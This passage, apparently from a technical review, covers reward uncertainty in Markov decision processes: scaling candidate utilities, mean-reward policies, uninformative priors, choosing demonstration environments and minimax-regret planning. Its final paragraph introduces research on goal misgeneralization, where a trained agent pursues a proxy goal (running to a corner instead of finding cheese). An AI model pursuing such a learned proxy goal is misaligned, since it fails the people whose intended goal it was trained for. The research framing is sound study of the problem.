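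Houlding therefore proposes a more general scaling. The decision-maker finds the best and worst combinations of outcome and preferences, sets them at 1 and 0, and places every other combination between them. In Houlding's example, a patient chooses between medical treatments that differ in speed of recovery, t, and freedom from side effects, s, both scored from 0 to 1. The patient may care only about recovery, with utility t, or about both equally, with utility 0.5t + 0.5s. Under both utility functions, the best outcome is a full score on each measure and the worst is zero on each. But the patient judges that someone who cares about both would have less at stake, and places that person's best outcome at 0.7 and worst at 0.2. The second utility function must then be multiplied by 0.5 and raised by 0.2. (Houlding gives 0.4 and 0.3, which do not satisfy the second of the thesis's own two equations.)

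The difference can change which treatment the patient should take. Suppose the two utility functions are equally likely, treatment X has t = 1 and s = 0, and treatment Y has t = 0.7 and s = 1. The patient should take Y with shared anchors at 0 and 1, where X has a mean of 0.75 and Y has 0.775, but X with Houlding's scaling, where X has 0.725 and Y has 0.66.

This flexibility requires the patient to compare one outcome for a person who cares only about recovery with another for a person who also minds side effects, a choice nobody can ever face. Houlding admits that a person who could rank every such combination would have much less reason to use the method, which was meant to cope with unknown preferences.

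### Scaling by range or by variance

Statistical methods avoid such questions by computing a scale from each candidate's own reward values. Range scaling divides each reward function by the difference between its best and worst values, and variance scaling divides it by its standard deviation over the available options. The LessWrong post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* also describes a max-mean method, which divides by the difference between the best value and the average.

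These methods can give different results. Suppose the menu grows to ten dishes: five kinds of seafood, a steak and four others. Under R1, the guest values any seafood at 10 and everything else at 0. Under R2, only the steak is worth 10.

| Scaling method | Divisor for R1 | Divisor for R2 | Mean value of seafood | Mean value of steak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
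| Best minus average | 5 | 9 | 1.2 | 0.44 |

Variance scaling gives the picky steak lover more weight, and the cook serves steak. The other two methods choose seafood.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favour variance scaling for deciding how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is correct, a problem with the same mathematical form. They argue that equal variance is the most plausible way to give every theory "equal say". This argument has some force for moral theories, or for several people who share one robot. It has less force when the candidates are guesses about what one person wants, because there is no obligation to give each guess an equal say.

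The guest is allergic to fish with probability 0.4 and otherwise slightly prefers it to meat. Range scaling gives this slight preference as much weight as the allergy, so fish has a mean scaled reward of 0.6 and meat has 0.4. The cook therefore serves fish, even though meat has much lower Bayesian regret on the original scale. With two options, variance scaling leads to the same choice.

Scaling also makes the decision depend on options that the agent would never choose. If the cook strikes four of the five seafood dishes off the ten-dish menu, both standard deviations become about 3.7. Variance scaling then prefers the remaining seafood dish to the steak, although neither guest has changed their mind about either. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an earlier post about work with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, describes a search for a principled method that found no clear winner. It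 reports that no normalisation can be independent of irrelevant alternatives and also satisfy two modest requirements: no single candidate dictates the result, and the agent never picks an option when another would be better under every candidate. Every normalisation that meets those two requirements is also vulnerable to lying, which matters if people report their own reward functions and want to influence the agent.

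The result also depends on whether one applies the formula separately in each situation or once overall, as *Best utility normalisation method to date?* points out. A guest who cares a little about the menu on weekdays and a great deal on Sundays would have the same influence every day if the cook rescaled daily. In an MDP, the options are policies, and a standard deviation over policies depends on how one counts them. Two policies that differ only in a rarely reached state would count as two options, though their values are almost equal.

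### A unit from the evidence

Often the candidates already share a unit. If they all estimate a shop's profit in euros, or the years of life that a treatment adds, the differences in size between them are information that rescaling would destroy.

Human choices can also supply a unit. If the agent knows β, the rationality parameter in Jeon and colleagues' formula, a person's error rate determines the size of a reward difference. With β = 0.04, a fish lover for whom fish is worth 10 more than meat names fish 60% of the time. If meat lovers name meat 69% of the time, then under the same β, meat is worth 20 more than fish to them.

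The model that produced the posterior already contains this unit, but using it assumes that every possible guest has the same β. The choices reveal only the product of β and the reward, so the meat lovers might care no more than the fish lovers but be more attentive, with β = 0.08. With the posterior still at 0.6 and 0.4, the cook serves meat if β is the same for all guests, and fish if the meat lovers are only more attentive. An expert who never errs provides no unit, because any policy that is optimal for R is also optimal for 100R. The scale then comes entirely from the prior.

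A unit with a meaning outside the calculation therefore seems the best choice where one exists, with anchors as the next best. Statistical scaling is easiest to defend when the candidates represent parties with a claim to equal influence. With any of these methods, it also helps to check how far a candidate's scale could move before the decision changed. The cook's decision changes when the scale moves by a factor of 1.23, which is a small margin for a scale based on guesswork.

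### Computing the mean

With a unit in hand, computing the mean-reward policy takes four steps.

1. Draw reward functions from the posterior.
2. Put each of them on the common scale.
3. Average them separately for each state, or for each state-action pair if the reward depends on the action.
4. Solve the MDP once, with the average as its reward function.

The first step usually uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the space of reward functions that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Lazzati and Metelli note that existing MCMC algorithms can approximate the mean reward for almost any prior.

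The amount of computation in the second step depends on the method. With anchors, it takes a subtraction and a division per sample. Range scaling requires the best and worst values that any policy can achieve, so it adds two planning problems per sample, one with reward R and one with reward −R.

The number of samples matters most when two policies have similar mean values. Fish has a mean value 0.5 higher than the omelette, but its value is 4.5 higher under R1 and 5.5 lower under R2. The cook would pick the wrong dish about 13% of the time from 100 independent samples, and less than 0.1% of the time from 1,000. Successive MCMC samples are correlated, so the cook would need more of them for the same accuracy. A wrong choice between policies this close adds little to the Bayesian regret, in this case 0.5 for serving the omelette instead of fish.

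Solving the MDP for each sample and choosing the policy that is optimal most often can give a different answer from maximising the mean reward. In the allergy example, 60% of the samples favour fish, but meat has the higher mean reward. If fish lovers and meat lovers are equally likely, the omelette has the highest mean reward, even though it is not the best choice in any sample.

### Averaging parameters instead of rewards

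Reward functions usually have parameters, which can sometimes be averaged in place of the rewards themselves. If the reward has the form w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …, it is linear in the weights, so averaging the weights gives exactly the average reward, provided that any rescaling is done first.

For other forms of reward function, averaging the parameters can give a very different result from averaging the rewards. Suppose a heating system earns 10 whenever the room is within one degree of the occupant's preferred temperature, which is equally likely to be 18 or 24 degrees. The average parameter is 21 degrees, but a system that keeps the room at 21 earns nothing in either case, so its regret is 10. The average of the two reward functions is 5 near 18 degrees, 5 near 24 and 0 at 21. The mean-reward policy therefore picks either 18 or 24 degrees, with a Bayesian regret of 5. Similarly,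 averaging the outputs of several neural-network reward functions gives their mean reward, but averaging their weights generally does not.

Sometimes the average parameter does not exist. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, model a population of patients who may face prenatal testing as a mixture of several types. Each type's utility function is a sum of smaller functions, each involving only a few of the relevant variables, such as the choice of test or the loss of the pregnancy. Within a type, the utilities are linear in a vector of weights with a Gaussian distribution, so the mean weights give the mean utilities. But the smaller functions can differ between types, giving weight vectors of different lengths. Averaging across types therefore requires first converting the weights into a utility for every outcome.

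### A uniform prior is not neutral about behaviour

The mean also depends on the prior, especially when demonstrations leave many reward functions possible. A common choice is to let every reward lie between −1 and 1 and to treat all combinations as equally likely. Ramachandran and Amir proposed such a prior for cases without special knowledge. The shared range also settles the candidates' scale. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in some environments this prior makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others, even though it weights all reward combinations equally. This is true whether the expert always acts optimally or follows one of two common soft-max models.

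The effect appears even with only two rooms. In each room, the agent can stay or move to the other, which gives four deterministic policies. Let γ = 0.9, and draw the four rewards, one for each action in each room, independently and uniformly between −1 and 1.

| Policy | Probability that it is optimal |
|---|---|
| Settle in room 1 | 34% |
| Settle in room 2 | 34% |
| Always move | 29% |
| Always stay | 3% |

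Always staying is optimal only if the two rooms are almost equally good. Otherwise an agent in the worse room gains by moving, despite the one-off penalty for doing so.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the prior is for. For someone who believes that the four rewards are independent and uniform, the 3% is a correct conclusion about behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli want a prior for someone without such beliefs, and hold that an uninformative prior should treat every policy the expert might demonstrate as equally likely.

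They achieve this by bounding two other quantities, the value of every state under the best policy and the penalty for every other action. The penalty is the return the agent loses by taking that action once. Their prior is uniform over all reward functions for which these values and penalties stay within fixed limits. If the limits are wide enough, this set contains the whole original box.

The equal treatment follows from a change of variables. For any given policy, each reward function that makes it optimal corresponds to one list of state values and one list of penalties. This correspondence is linear, so it scales volumes by a constant factor that depends on the policy. For an infallible expert, Lazzati and Metelli multiply the limit on state values by a number that exactly cancels this factor, so every policy gets the same share of the prior. In the two rooms, each of the four policies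 now has probability 25%. Always staying rises from 3% because the limit on its state values is 4.4 times the limit for always moving.

For the two soft-max models, the limits are the same for all policies, and the equality holds for policies that give every action at least some minimum probability. All these priors depend on the environment in which the expert acted, and the equality can fail in another environment. Lazzati and Metelli call the prior a "mathematical tool" for weighting the candidates and do not present it as a belief about the expert's wishes. It would be odd for such a belief to depend on the environment of the demonstration, since the wishes presumably existed beforehand. The policy that is optimal for the resulting mean reward has the lowest regret averaged over the prior's weights, but this average is the agent's Bayesian regret only if the weights match its beliefs.

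### Average rewards without sampling

With these priors, the mean reward has a simple formula. Take an infallible expert who visits every state. The possible state values are spread evenly around zero, so their average is zero. The penalty for each action that the expert did not take is spread evenly between zero and its limit, so its average is half the limit. The mean reward is therefore zero for the expert's action and the same negative number for every other action. After rescaling, the result is

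- 1 for the expert's action in a state the expert visits;
- 0 for any other action in such a state;
- 1 divided by the number of actions, for every action in a state the expert never visits.

When an expert chooses actions at random, the formulas use the probabilities of those actions and require that the expert can reach every state. Suppose an expert takes three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the mean reward of an action is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the most likely action, which gives 0, −1.67 and −2.77. In the maximum causal entropy model, where the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, the mean reward is the logarithm of the action's probability, which gives −0.22, −1.90 and −3.00.

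None of this requires MCMC or knowledge of the transition model in which the expert acted. The agent needs only recordings of the expert, but how many it needs depends greatly on the model of the expert. Suppose the expert visits 20 states, and each run has at least a 10% chance of including the rarest. For an infallible expert, about 60 runs are enough to recover the mean reward exactly with 95% probability, because the agent needs to see each state only once. For the maximum causal entropy model with 20 states, five actions and a minimum action probability of 0.05, the corresponding sufficient number for an error of at most 0.1 is about 26 million runs. This is probably far more than necessary, but estimating small probabilities still takes much more data than recording which states and actions occurred.

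In the original environment, any policy that is optimal for this mean reward is also optimal for the expert's true reward, as long as the model of the expert is correct. A new environment is harder because the agent may be unable to copy the expert everywhere. Suppose the expert avoided a staircase in one place and took a slightly cleaner corridor in another, and a robot in a new building can copy only one of these choices, once. For an infallible expert, the formula gives both choices the same reward, since under the prior each departure from the expert causes the same average loss in reward. The demonstration is consistent with this, but most designers would know that avoiding the staircase matters more.

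### What the simulations show

Lazzati and Metelli illustrated their method on a 10-by-10 grid where the agent could move in four directions or stay put. They computed the mean reward from the expert's policy in one grid and planned with it in another, where each direction had the opposite effect, so that "left" moved the agent right. They also varied the starting cell and the discount factor, and closed off certain cells in some runs.

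In one test, the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. The test compared the mean-reward policy with a mimic, the policy whose discounted visit counts in the new grid come closest to the expert's counts in the old one. The two behaved similarly, and both tried to repeat the expert's actions in the cells the expert had visited. The mimic gave more weight to cells where the expert spent more time, while the mean-reward policy treated all visited cells equally. Tests with a randomising expert gave similar results.

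These simulations show how the policy behaves but do not measure its regret, because Lazzati and Metelli did not draw a true reward function, hide it and check how much of that reward the policy collected in the new grid. The reversed controls suggest why that test would matter. The mean reward function rewards the agent for choosing "right" in the cells that the expert crossed, even though "right" now moves it the other way. An expert who wanted to reach the last cell would choose "left". Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier researchers considered using the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities as a reward and found that it can lead to errors in new environments.

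The method is currently limited to problems small enough to list every state, and it is meant for a designer who knows nothing about the expert's reward beyond the demonstrations. A designer who believes the expert cared about which states it reached, and not which actions it took, can use a prior in which the reward depends only on the state. The simple formulas then no longer apply, and the designer has to estimate the mean by sampling.

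## Planning when the transition model is known, uncertain or adversarial

The last step in computing the mean-reward policy is solving the MDP with R-bar as its reward, which requires a transition model T. Designers often don't have a single reliable one. A robot may move to a new building, and a doctor can't be sure how strongly a particular patient will respond to a drug. How much R-bar still helps depends on whether the agent learns T before it acts. If it has to commit to one policy without learning T, it also matters whether it knows how probable each T is or its designer will judge the policy by the worst T in some set.

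### When the agent learns T before it acts

Suppose a robot can inspect the new building before it plans. Whatever transition model T it finds, the policy that is optimal for R-bar in T has the lowest Bayesian regret there, because value is linear in the reward. The robot can use a different policy in each T, so it doesn't have to trade one model off against another. Replanning with R-bar in each T therefore also minimises the largest Bayesian regret over any set of transition models.

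The regret that remains under each transition model T is the value of perfect information under that model, which can vary a lot between models. For the cook, it was 4. If the butcher has failed to deliver and choosing meat yields nothing, the cook still serves fish, but the best alternative for a guest who wants meat is an omelette worth 5.5, so the remaining regret is 0.4 × 5.5 = 2.2.

Lazzati and Metelli allow the new environment to limit the policy's expected cost. Replanning with R-bar still works in that case, because a limit on a known cost only rules out some policies.

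### Rewards that agree in one environment and disagree in another

Two candidate rewards can make the same behaviour optimal in one environment and opposite behaviours optimal in another. Suppose a maze has two exits, reaching either one ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. Exit A is two steps from the start and worth 1. Exit B is five steps away and worth either 1 or −1, which the robot considers equally likely. An expert who knows the rewards walks to A in both cases, since A is worth 0.81 from the start and B at most 0.59, so the two candidates remain equally likely however many times the robot watches.

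In this maze, the robot loses no expected reward by not knowing which candidate is correct. If a wall closes off A, the best policy is to walk to B under one candidate and to avoid it under the other, and the value of perfect information rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.59, or about 0.30. A single demonstration by an infallible expert in the walled maze would show which candidate is correct.

Reward functions can even agree about the regret of every policy in one environment and still come apart in another. Give each state s a number φ(s) and define

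R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) φ(s′) − φ(s)

where the sum runs over next states s′. Under T, the added terms cancel along the way and leave only −φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy, so R and R′ give every policy the same regret. Now let φ be 10 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall. R′ then adds 9 to the reward for opening the kitchen door and takes 9 back, after discounting, once the robot is inside. If someone locks the door, the same action leaves the robot in the hall, where it collects 9 at every step and never pays it back. A robot that plans with R′ will push at the locked door forever, a policy that R′ values 90 higher than R does.

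Demonstrations in several environments help because R′ must explain the expert's behaviour in all of them, and few choices of φ cancel under every T. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite Cao and colleagues (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022) as showing that experts acting under different dynamics can, under certain conditions, reveal the reward function up to a constant.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

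Kleine Buening and colleagues let the learner choose the environments. Their criterion is the maximin Bayesian regret,

max over T of min over π of BR(π, T)

where BR(π, T) is the Bayesian regret of policy π in T. The inner minimum is the value of perfect information in T, so the learner looks for the environment in which knowing the reward function would be worth most. The procedure repeats four steps:

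1. Draw reward functions from the current posterior.
2. Find the environment with the largest remaining Bayesian regret.
3. Let the expert demonstrate the task there.
4. Update the posterior with all the demonstrations so far.

A learner that uses regret instead of a plain measure of uncertainty does not waste demonstrations on rewards in states that no good policy would visit. It also avoids impossible environments, such as a maze with no way out, because every policy does about equally badly in them and regret is close to zero.

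When the designer can alter each state's transitions separately, a form of value iteration approximates the search. It tracks the best value for each sampled reward function and for R-bar, and in each state it picks the transitions that most widen the gap between the average best value across the samples and the best value for R-bar. For an arbitrary collection of simulators, the learner has to take each simulator, train one policy for R-bar and one for each sampled reward function, then add up the shortfalls.

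Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a lemma about when the learner can stop. If the maximin Bayesian regret is zero, then for every T in the set, the policy that is optimal for R-bar in T is also optimal in T for every reward function with positive posterior probability. This follows because regret is never negative.

The lemma applies to an agent that replans in each environment, and it does not provide a single policy for all of them. It guarantees nothing if the posterior has ruled out the true reward function or if the agent is in an environment outside the set. It also does not cover a maximum that is small but positive. If the maximum is 0.1, a candidate with probability 0.05 could still have a regret of 2.

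In their maze experiment, the learner could place obstacles but not move the three goals or the lava. It saw two expert runs in each maze. After three mazes of its own choosing, it had found all three goals and most of the lava. A learner that always used the same maze found only the nearest goal, because the expert never went anywhere else. Random obstacles also failed to reveal all three goals, and some random mazes left the expert with no route to any goal. On another layout, eight random mazes were not enough.

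A larger experiment used simulated robots and a continuous maze. The team altered walls, gravity or body features to make 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 others for testing, and gave every method 50 expert runs. The table shows the average return in the test environments, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
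| Learn the reward, environments chosen by regret | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Learn the reward, environments chosen at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Learn the reward in one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copy the expert's actions | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Using several environments helped on most tasks. Choosing them by regret helped in the maze and for the swimmer, but random choice did at least as well for the other two robots, with differences within the margin of error. Copying the expert worked best for the swimmer, presumably because the altered bodies and gravity hardly changed how best to swim.

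This version of the method learns rewards with neural networks and has no posterior. It instead treats the estimates from the separate environments as equally likely candidates and replaces R-bar with an estimate fitted to all the demonstrations together. That joint estimate generally differs from the candidates' mean, so the lemma does not apply to it.

A test on small random MDPs comes closer to the theory. After each demonstration, the learner computed the posterior mean reward, planned with it in 500 new environments and measured the loss under the true reward. Averaged over five problems, demonstrations in environments chosen by regret led to lower losses over all ten rounds than demonstrations in random environments or a fixed one. They even led to slightly lower losses than demonstrations in the fixed environment when the learner was tested in that environment.

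### One policy for a random transition model

The agent may instead have to commit to a policy before it learns T. If R and T are independent, the policy's average value is

E[V(π; R, T)] = Σ E[μ(s, a)] × R-bar(s, a)

because the discounted visit counts μ now depend on T but still not on R. The agent can therefore average the rewards as before, and should look for the policy with the highest average value under R-bar over the possible transition models. It generally can't average the transition models too. The probability of a path is a product of transition probabilities, and the average of a product need not equal the product of the averages.

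Suppose a robot must pass two doors with the same lock to collect a reward of 1, ignoring discounting. Its key works either always or never, with equal probability, so its chance of getting through both doors is 0.5. In the averaged transition model, each door opens with probability 0.5 independently of the other, which gives a chance of only 0.25. If the robot can instead collect 0.4 by staying outside, planning with the averaged model makes it stay, with a Bayesian regret of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Trying the doors would have a regret of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

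The averaged model can also be too optimistic. Suppose the robot can try a single door as often as it likes, each attempt takes one step, and γ = 0.9. In the averaged model, a door that stays shut may open on the next attempt, so trying until it opens is worth 0.82. But a key that fails once will always fail, so this policy is actually worth 0.45. A robot planning with the averaged model would therefore choose the door over an alternative worth 0.6, and its regret would be 0.3 instead of 0.15.

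Averaging the transition model T is exact when no path uses the same uncertain transition twice and the uncertain transitions are independent, as with two doors that have unrelated locks.

### When rewards and transitions are correlated

If R and T are correlated, even averaging the rewards can go wrong. A guide robot watches a resident, who knows the town well, walk to the station by the main road instead of through the park. Beforehand, the robot thought the park gate was equally likely to be open or locked. It also thought, independently, that the park was equally likely to be pleasant, making that route worth 4 more than the road, or unpleasant, making it worth 1 less. The resident's choice rules out an open gate with a pleasant park. The other three combinations now each have probability 1/3.

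The mean reward for crossing the park is (4 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0.67 relative to the road, and the gate is open with probability 1/3. A robot that averages the rewards before accounting for the gate values trying the park at 0.22, assuming it can turn back from a locked gate without penalty. But the gate is open only in a case where the park is unpleasant, so trying it is worth −0.33. Taking the road gives zero regret in all three cases.

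The agent can fix this by averaging the rewards separately for each T. The mean reward for the park is −1 when the gate is open and 1.5 when it is locked, but the agent can't reach the park when the gate is locked. An agent that learns T before acting needs the same correction. If it finds the gate open, it should plan with −1 rather than the overall mean of 0.67.

Demonstrations can easily create such correlations, because an expert's choice reflects both rewards and transitions. Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, infer T from a nearly optimal expert whose reward function they know. They require that in every state the actions the expert took have a long-run value at least ε higher than those the expert avoided. An action's long-run value depends on its reward and on where it leads. If R is also uncertain, an avoided action may be unrewarding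 or may lead somewhere bad, and evidence for one explanation weakens the other. The paper also extends the method to learn R and T jointly. Anyone sampling from such a joint posterior should keep each reward function paired with the transition model drawn with it.

### Planning for several models at once

A multi-model MDP consists of a set of complete models, each with its own transitions and possibly its own rewards, and a weight for each model. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) uses the framework of Steimle and colleagues (2021), in which the weights can come from expert judgement, Bayesian inference or a uniform prior. The goal is to find the single policy with the highest weighted average return over the models. If the weights are the agent's posterior over pairs of R and T, this policy also has the lowest Bayesian regret among those considered,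 because the average benchmark is the same for every policy. This holds whether or not R and T are correlated.

If R and T are independent, the agent can still save computation by replacing the sampled reward functions with R-bar. With 50 sampled reward functions and 20 transition models, it then plans for 20 models instead of 1,000 pairs.

The planning problem is harder than an ordinary MDP because, as *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* notes, the value function no longer gives the value of being in a state. For the robot with two doors, the state between the doors has a value of 1 if the key works and 0 if it doesn't, which averages to 0.5. But a robot between the doors knows that its key works, so the value of being there is 1.

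Planning backwards from the end therefore requires different weights in each state. The right weight for a model is its original weight times the probability that the policy reaches the state in that model, which depends on the agent's earlier decisions. With the decisions at all other time steps fixed, these weights are known and the best action at the remaining time step is easy to find. Coordinate ascent uses this to improve the policy one time step at a time, but it can get stuck at a policy that no change at a single time step improves.

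The agent may also benefit from memory. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) note in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* that the best policy can depend on the history when uncertainties at different states are linked, because past transitions then give information about later ones. At the single door, a robot with memory can try once and go elsewhere if the door stays shut. This is worth 0.72, compared with 0.6 for leaving at once and 0.45 for trying forever. Averaging the rewards remains valid for such policies if R and T are independent, because observing transitions then gives no information about R.

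### Replacing unknown dynamics by their mean

Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, use the mean transition model in a different problem, where an agent learns over many episodes and its regret adds up. Their algorithm, VAPOR, first solves the case of known dynamics and unknown rewards. To extend it to unknown dynamics, they convert the agent's posterior into a substitute with two changes:

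- the transition model is known and equals the posterior mean;
- each reward has a Gaussian distribution with the same mean as before but a larger variance.

An algorithm's total Bayesian regret in the real problem is provably at most its regret in a substitute problem, where the dynamics are known and equal to their mean but the rewards are more uncertain. Any regret bound for known dynamics therefore carries over, provided it can handle the extra reward uncertainty. Without this extra uncertainty, an agent that trusted the mean dynamics completely would have no reason to try transitions it had rarely used.

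The extra variance can be large. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, the mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the noise in each observed reward has a scale of 1. After 100 visits to an action at the first step, the bound on the standard deviation of its mean reward is 0.14 if the dynamics are known, compared with about 2 in the substitute problem.

For VAPOR, with S states, A actions, L steps per episode and K steps in total, the bound on total regret grows from order √(SAK) to order L√(SAK), ignoring logarithms. The larger bound is within a factor of √L of the best any algorithm can achieve.

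The proof assumes that the transition probabilities for different state-action pairs have independent Dirichlet distributions, and that each state belongs to one time step, so no path can use the same uncertain transition twice. Under these assumptions, planning once with R-bar and the mean transition model is already exact for an agent that has only one episode and can't adapt during it. The two doors with a shared lock violate these assumptions, so the conversion doesn't justify averaging T there.

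### One policy against the worst transition model

A policy that does well on average may do badly under some T. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, make this point about averaging over models, which Steimle and colleagues had applied to blood pressure and cholesterol treatment. A designer may therefore want one policy whose Bayesian regret is small in every T from a set. Adding and subtracting the best value under R-bar splits that regret into two parts:

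BR(π, T) = [V*(R-bar, T) − V(π; R-bar, T)] + [E[V*(R, T)] − V*(R-bar, T)]

The first bracket is the policy's regret if R-bar were the true reward function. The second is the value of perfect information in T, which no policy can change. An agent that knows T can therefore ignore the second bracket, but an agent that must commit to one policy for all T can't, because it affects which T is worst.

Suppose the agent chooses between a and b, which lead to different end states under T1 and T2. Under T1, a yields 1 and b yields 0. Under T2, a yields 1.8 or −1.8 with equal probability, depending on the true reward function, and b yields 1, so the mean rewards are 0 for a and 1 for b. Knowing the reward function doesn't increase the agent's expected reward under T1. Under T2 it increases it by 0.4, from 1 to 1.4, because the informed agent chooses a and gets 1.8 half the time, and otherwise chooses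 b and gets 1.

| Probability of choosing a | Worst-case regret under R-bar | Bayesian regret in T1 | Bayesian regret in T2 | Worst-case Bayesian regret over T1 and T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

A designer who treats R-bar as the true reward function and minimises worst-case regret over T1 and T2 will choose a with probability 0.5, which gives a worst-case Bayesian regret of 0.9. Choosing a with probability 0.3 lowers this to 0.7. The agent then does worse in T1 but better in T2, where its ignorance of the reward already adds 0.4 to the regret.

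Using R-bar alone adds no worst-case Bayesian regret if the value of perfect information is the same in every T. Otherwise, it adds at most the difference between the largest and smallest values of perfect information, which is 0.4 here. A designer who can estimate this difference can decide whether the correction is worth making.

### Why the order of max and min matters

An agent that learns T before choosing would take a under T1 and b under T2, with Bayesian regret of 0 and 0.4 respectively, so the maximin value is 0.4. The minimax value, for an agent that must choose before it learns T, is 0.7. The minimax value can never be lower than the maximin value, because an agent that knows T can always use the same policy as one that doesn't. The gap of 0.3 is the extra worst-case regret from having to use one policy for both models.

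The gap comes from what the agent knows, not from the order of the moves alone. If an adversary fixes T by tossing a fair coin and keeps the result secret, every policy has an average Bayesian regret of 0.7, even though the agent moves second. Kleine Buening and colleagues state that they want the maximin environment, not the minimax policy. Their criterion is right for deciding where to ask for a demonstration, but the value it gives would be too optimistic a guarantee for a robot that can't identify its environment.

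*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) studies a compromise between these extremes, in which the agent prepares a small set of policies in advance and picks one as it learns about T. Its example is an actuator with an unknown slip p between 0 and 1, which succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)², where c is its calibration. The best single calibration is 1/2, with a worst-case regret of 1/4 over p. With the three calibrations 0, 1/2 and 1, the worst-case regret falls to 1/16, and with five it falls to 1/64. These figures assume that the agent picks the best member of the set, so they leave out any regret from finding out which one that is. In the example with T1 and T2, two policies are enough to reach 0.4.

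### Why the minimax policy is hard to compute

Finding the worst T for a policy's value is fairly easy if the transitions for different state-action pairs can vary independently. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* treats the search as another MDP, in which the adversary picks transitions instead of actions, and solves it with ordinary dynamic programming. Finding the worst T for regret is harder because both the policy's value and the benchmark change with T.

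Rigter and colleagues tried to extend dynamic programming to regret. For known T, they write the regret from a state recursively, as the loss from the action taken there, compared with the best action in the same model, plus the expected regret from the next state. For uncertain T, their algorithm lets an adversary pick the worst model at every step. They state that this gives the exact minimax regret policy if the uncertainties at different state-action pairs are independent.

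A small route-planning problem contradicts this claim. A van must choose its route in advance. It can drive through town, on street a or street b, or use the ring road. Each of the three routes may be blocked, independently of the others. A blockage delays the van by 10 minutes on either street and by 15 on the ring road, and a clear route causes no delay. Driving through town on street a has a worst-case regret of 10, which occurs when a is blocked and another route is clear. The ring road has a worst-case regret of 15, so the van should go through town.

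The recursion instead adds two losses for the town. At the first junction, the adversary blocks both streets and leaves the ring road clear, for a loss of 10. In the town, it blocks street a and leaves b clear, for another loss of 10. The total of 20 exceeds the 15 for the ring road, so the algorithm picks the ring road. But street b can't be both blocked and clear. The adversary's choices are linked even when the transitions are not, because the loss from an action depends on the best value available afterwards, and therefore on transitions elsewhere.

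More recent complexity results make an efficient exact method unlikely. Engelen and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over transition models is NP-hard and coNP-hard, even when the uncertainties are independent. A fast general algorithm for this problem would therefore also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm. Song and Marrero show that even deciding whether a given policy exceeds a regret limit under some transition model T is NP-hard.

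Checking only the extreme transition models isn't enough either, because the largest loss can lie between them. In an example from Engelen and colleagues, an agent with γ = 0.5 heads for a goal but slips with probability x. After a slip, one policy returns to the start and tries again, and the other gives up. Giving up yields x(1 − x)/(4 − x) less than trying again. This loss is zero at x = 0, where the agent never slips, and at x = 1, where trying again is useless. It is largest, about 0.07, at x ≈ 0.54. Song and Marrero give a three-state example in which the worst loss is 1.63, while the largest loss at any extreme model is 1.43.

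Rigter and colleagues approximate the worst-case regret with a recursion that never underestimates it. They tighten this upper bound by letting the adversary change models only every n steps. They tested the method on medical treatment, disaster rescue and an underwater glider in the Norwegian Sea, using 12 or 15 sampled models per problem. In general, it had clearly lower worst-case regret than planning in the averaged model or maximising the worst-case value. In the medical problems, letting the adversary change models less often lowered the average normalised regret from 0.60 to 0.50 but raised the computing time from 5 to 78 seconds.

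Song and Marrero instead compute an upper bound on the loss, so they can prove that a policy is safe without finding the exact worst case. The simplest bound is the best value in any model minus the policy's lowest value in any model. It can overstate the loss because the two values may come from different models, and their refined bounds keep more of the dependence between them. In a study of blood pressure treatment, they used such bounds to find sets of treatments from which doctors and patients could choose freely. They limited the expected loss to 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about 11 days of healthy life, under every forecast considered.

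They could guarantee a choice of treatments for 93.6% of about 32 million US adults with more than one admissible treatment. When the same construction ignored the uncertainty in the forecasts, its recommendations met the limit for only 0.2%. An agent with a posterior over rewards could compute such a bound using the posterior mean reward, R-bar, and then add the largest value of perfect information under any T. The sum would bound its Bayesian regret under every T.

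### Training one policy across many environments

Recent work uses regret to train neural-network policies across large collections of environments, or levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes the training as a game between a student, which is trained to minimise its regret, and a teacher, which picks the levels where the student's regret is highest. If the rewards meet certain conditions and the game reaches an equilibrium, the student can solve every solvable level. In practice, the best policy for each level is unknown, so the teacher has to approximate the regret.

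*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to agents that learn the wrong goal. In its main example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that runs to the corner does almost as well in training as one that looks for the cheese, but fails when the cheese is elsewhere.

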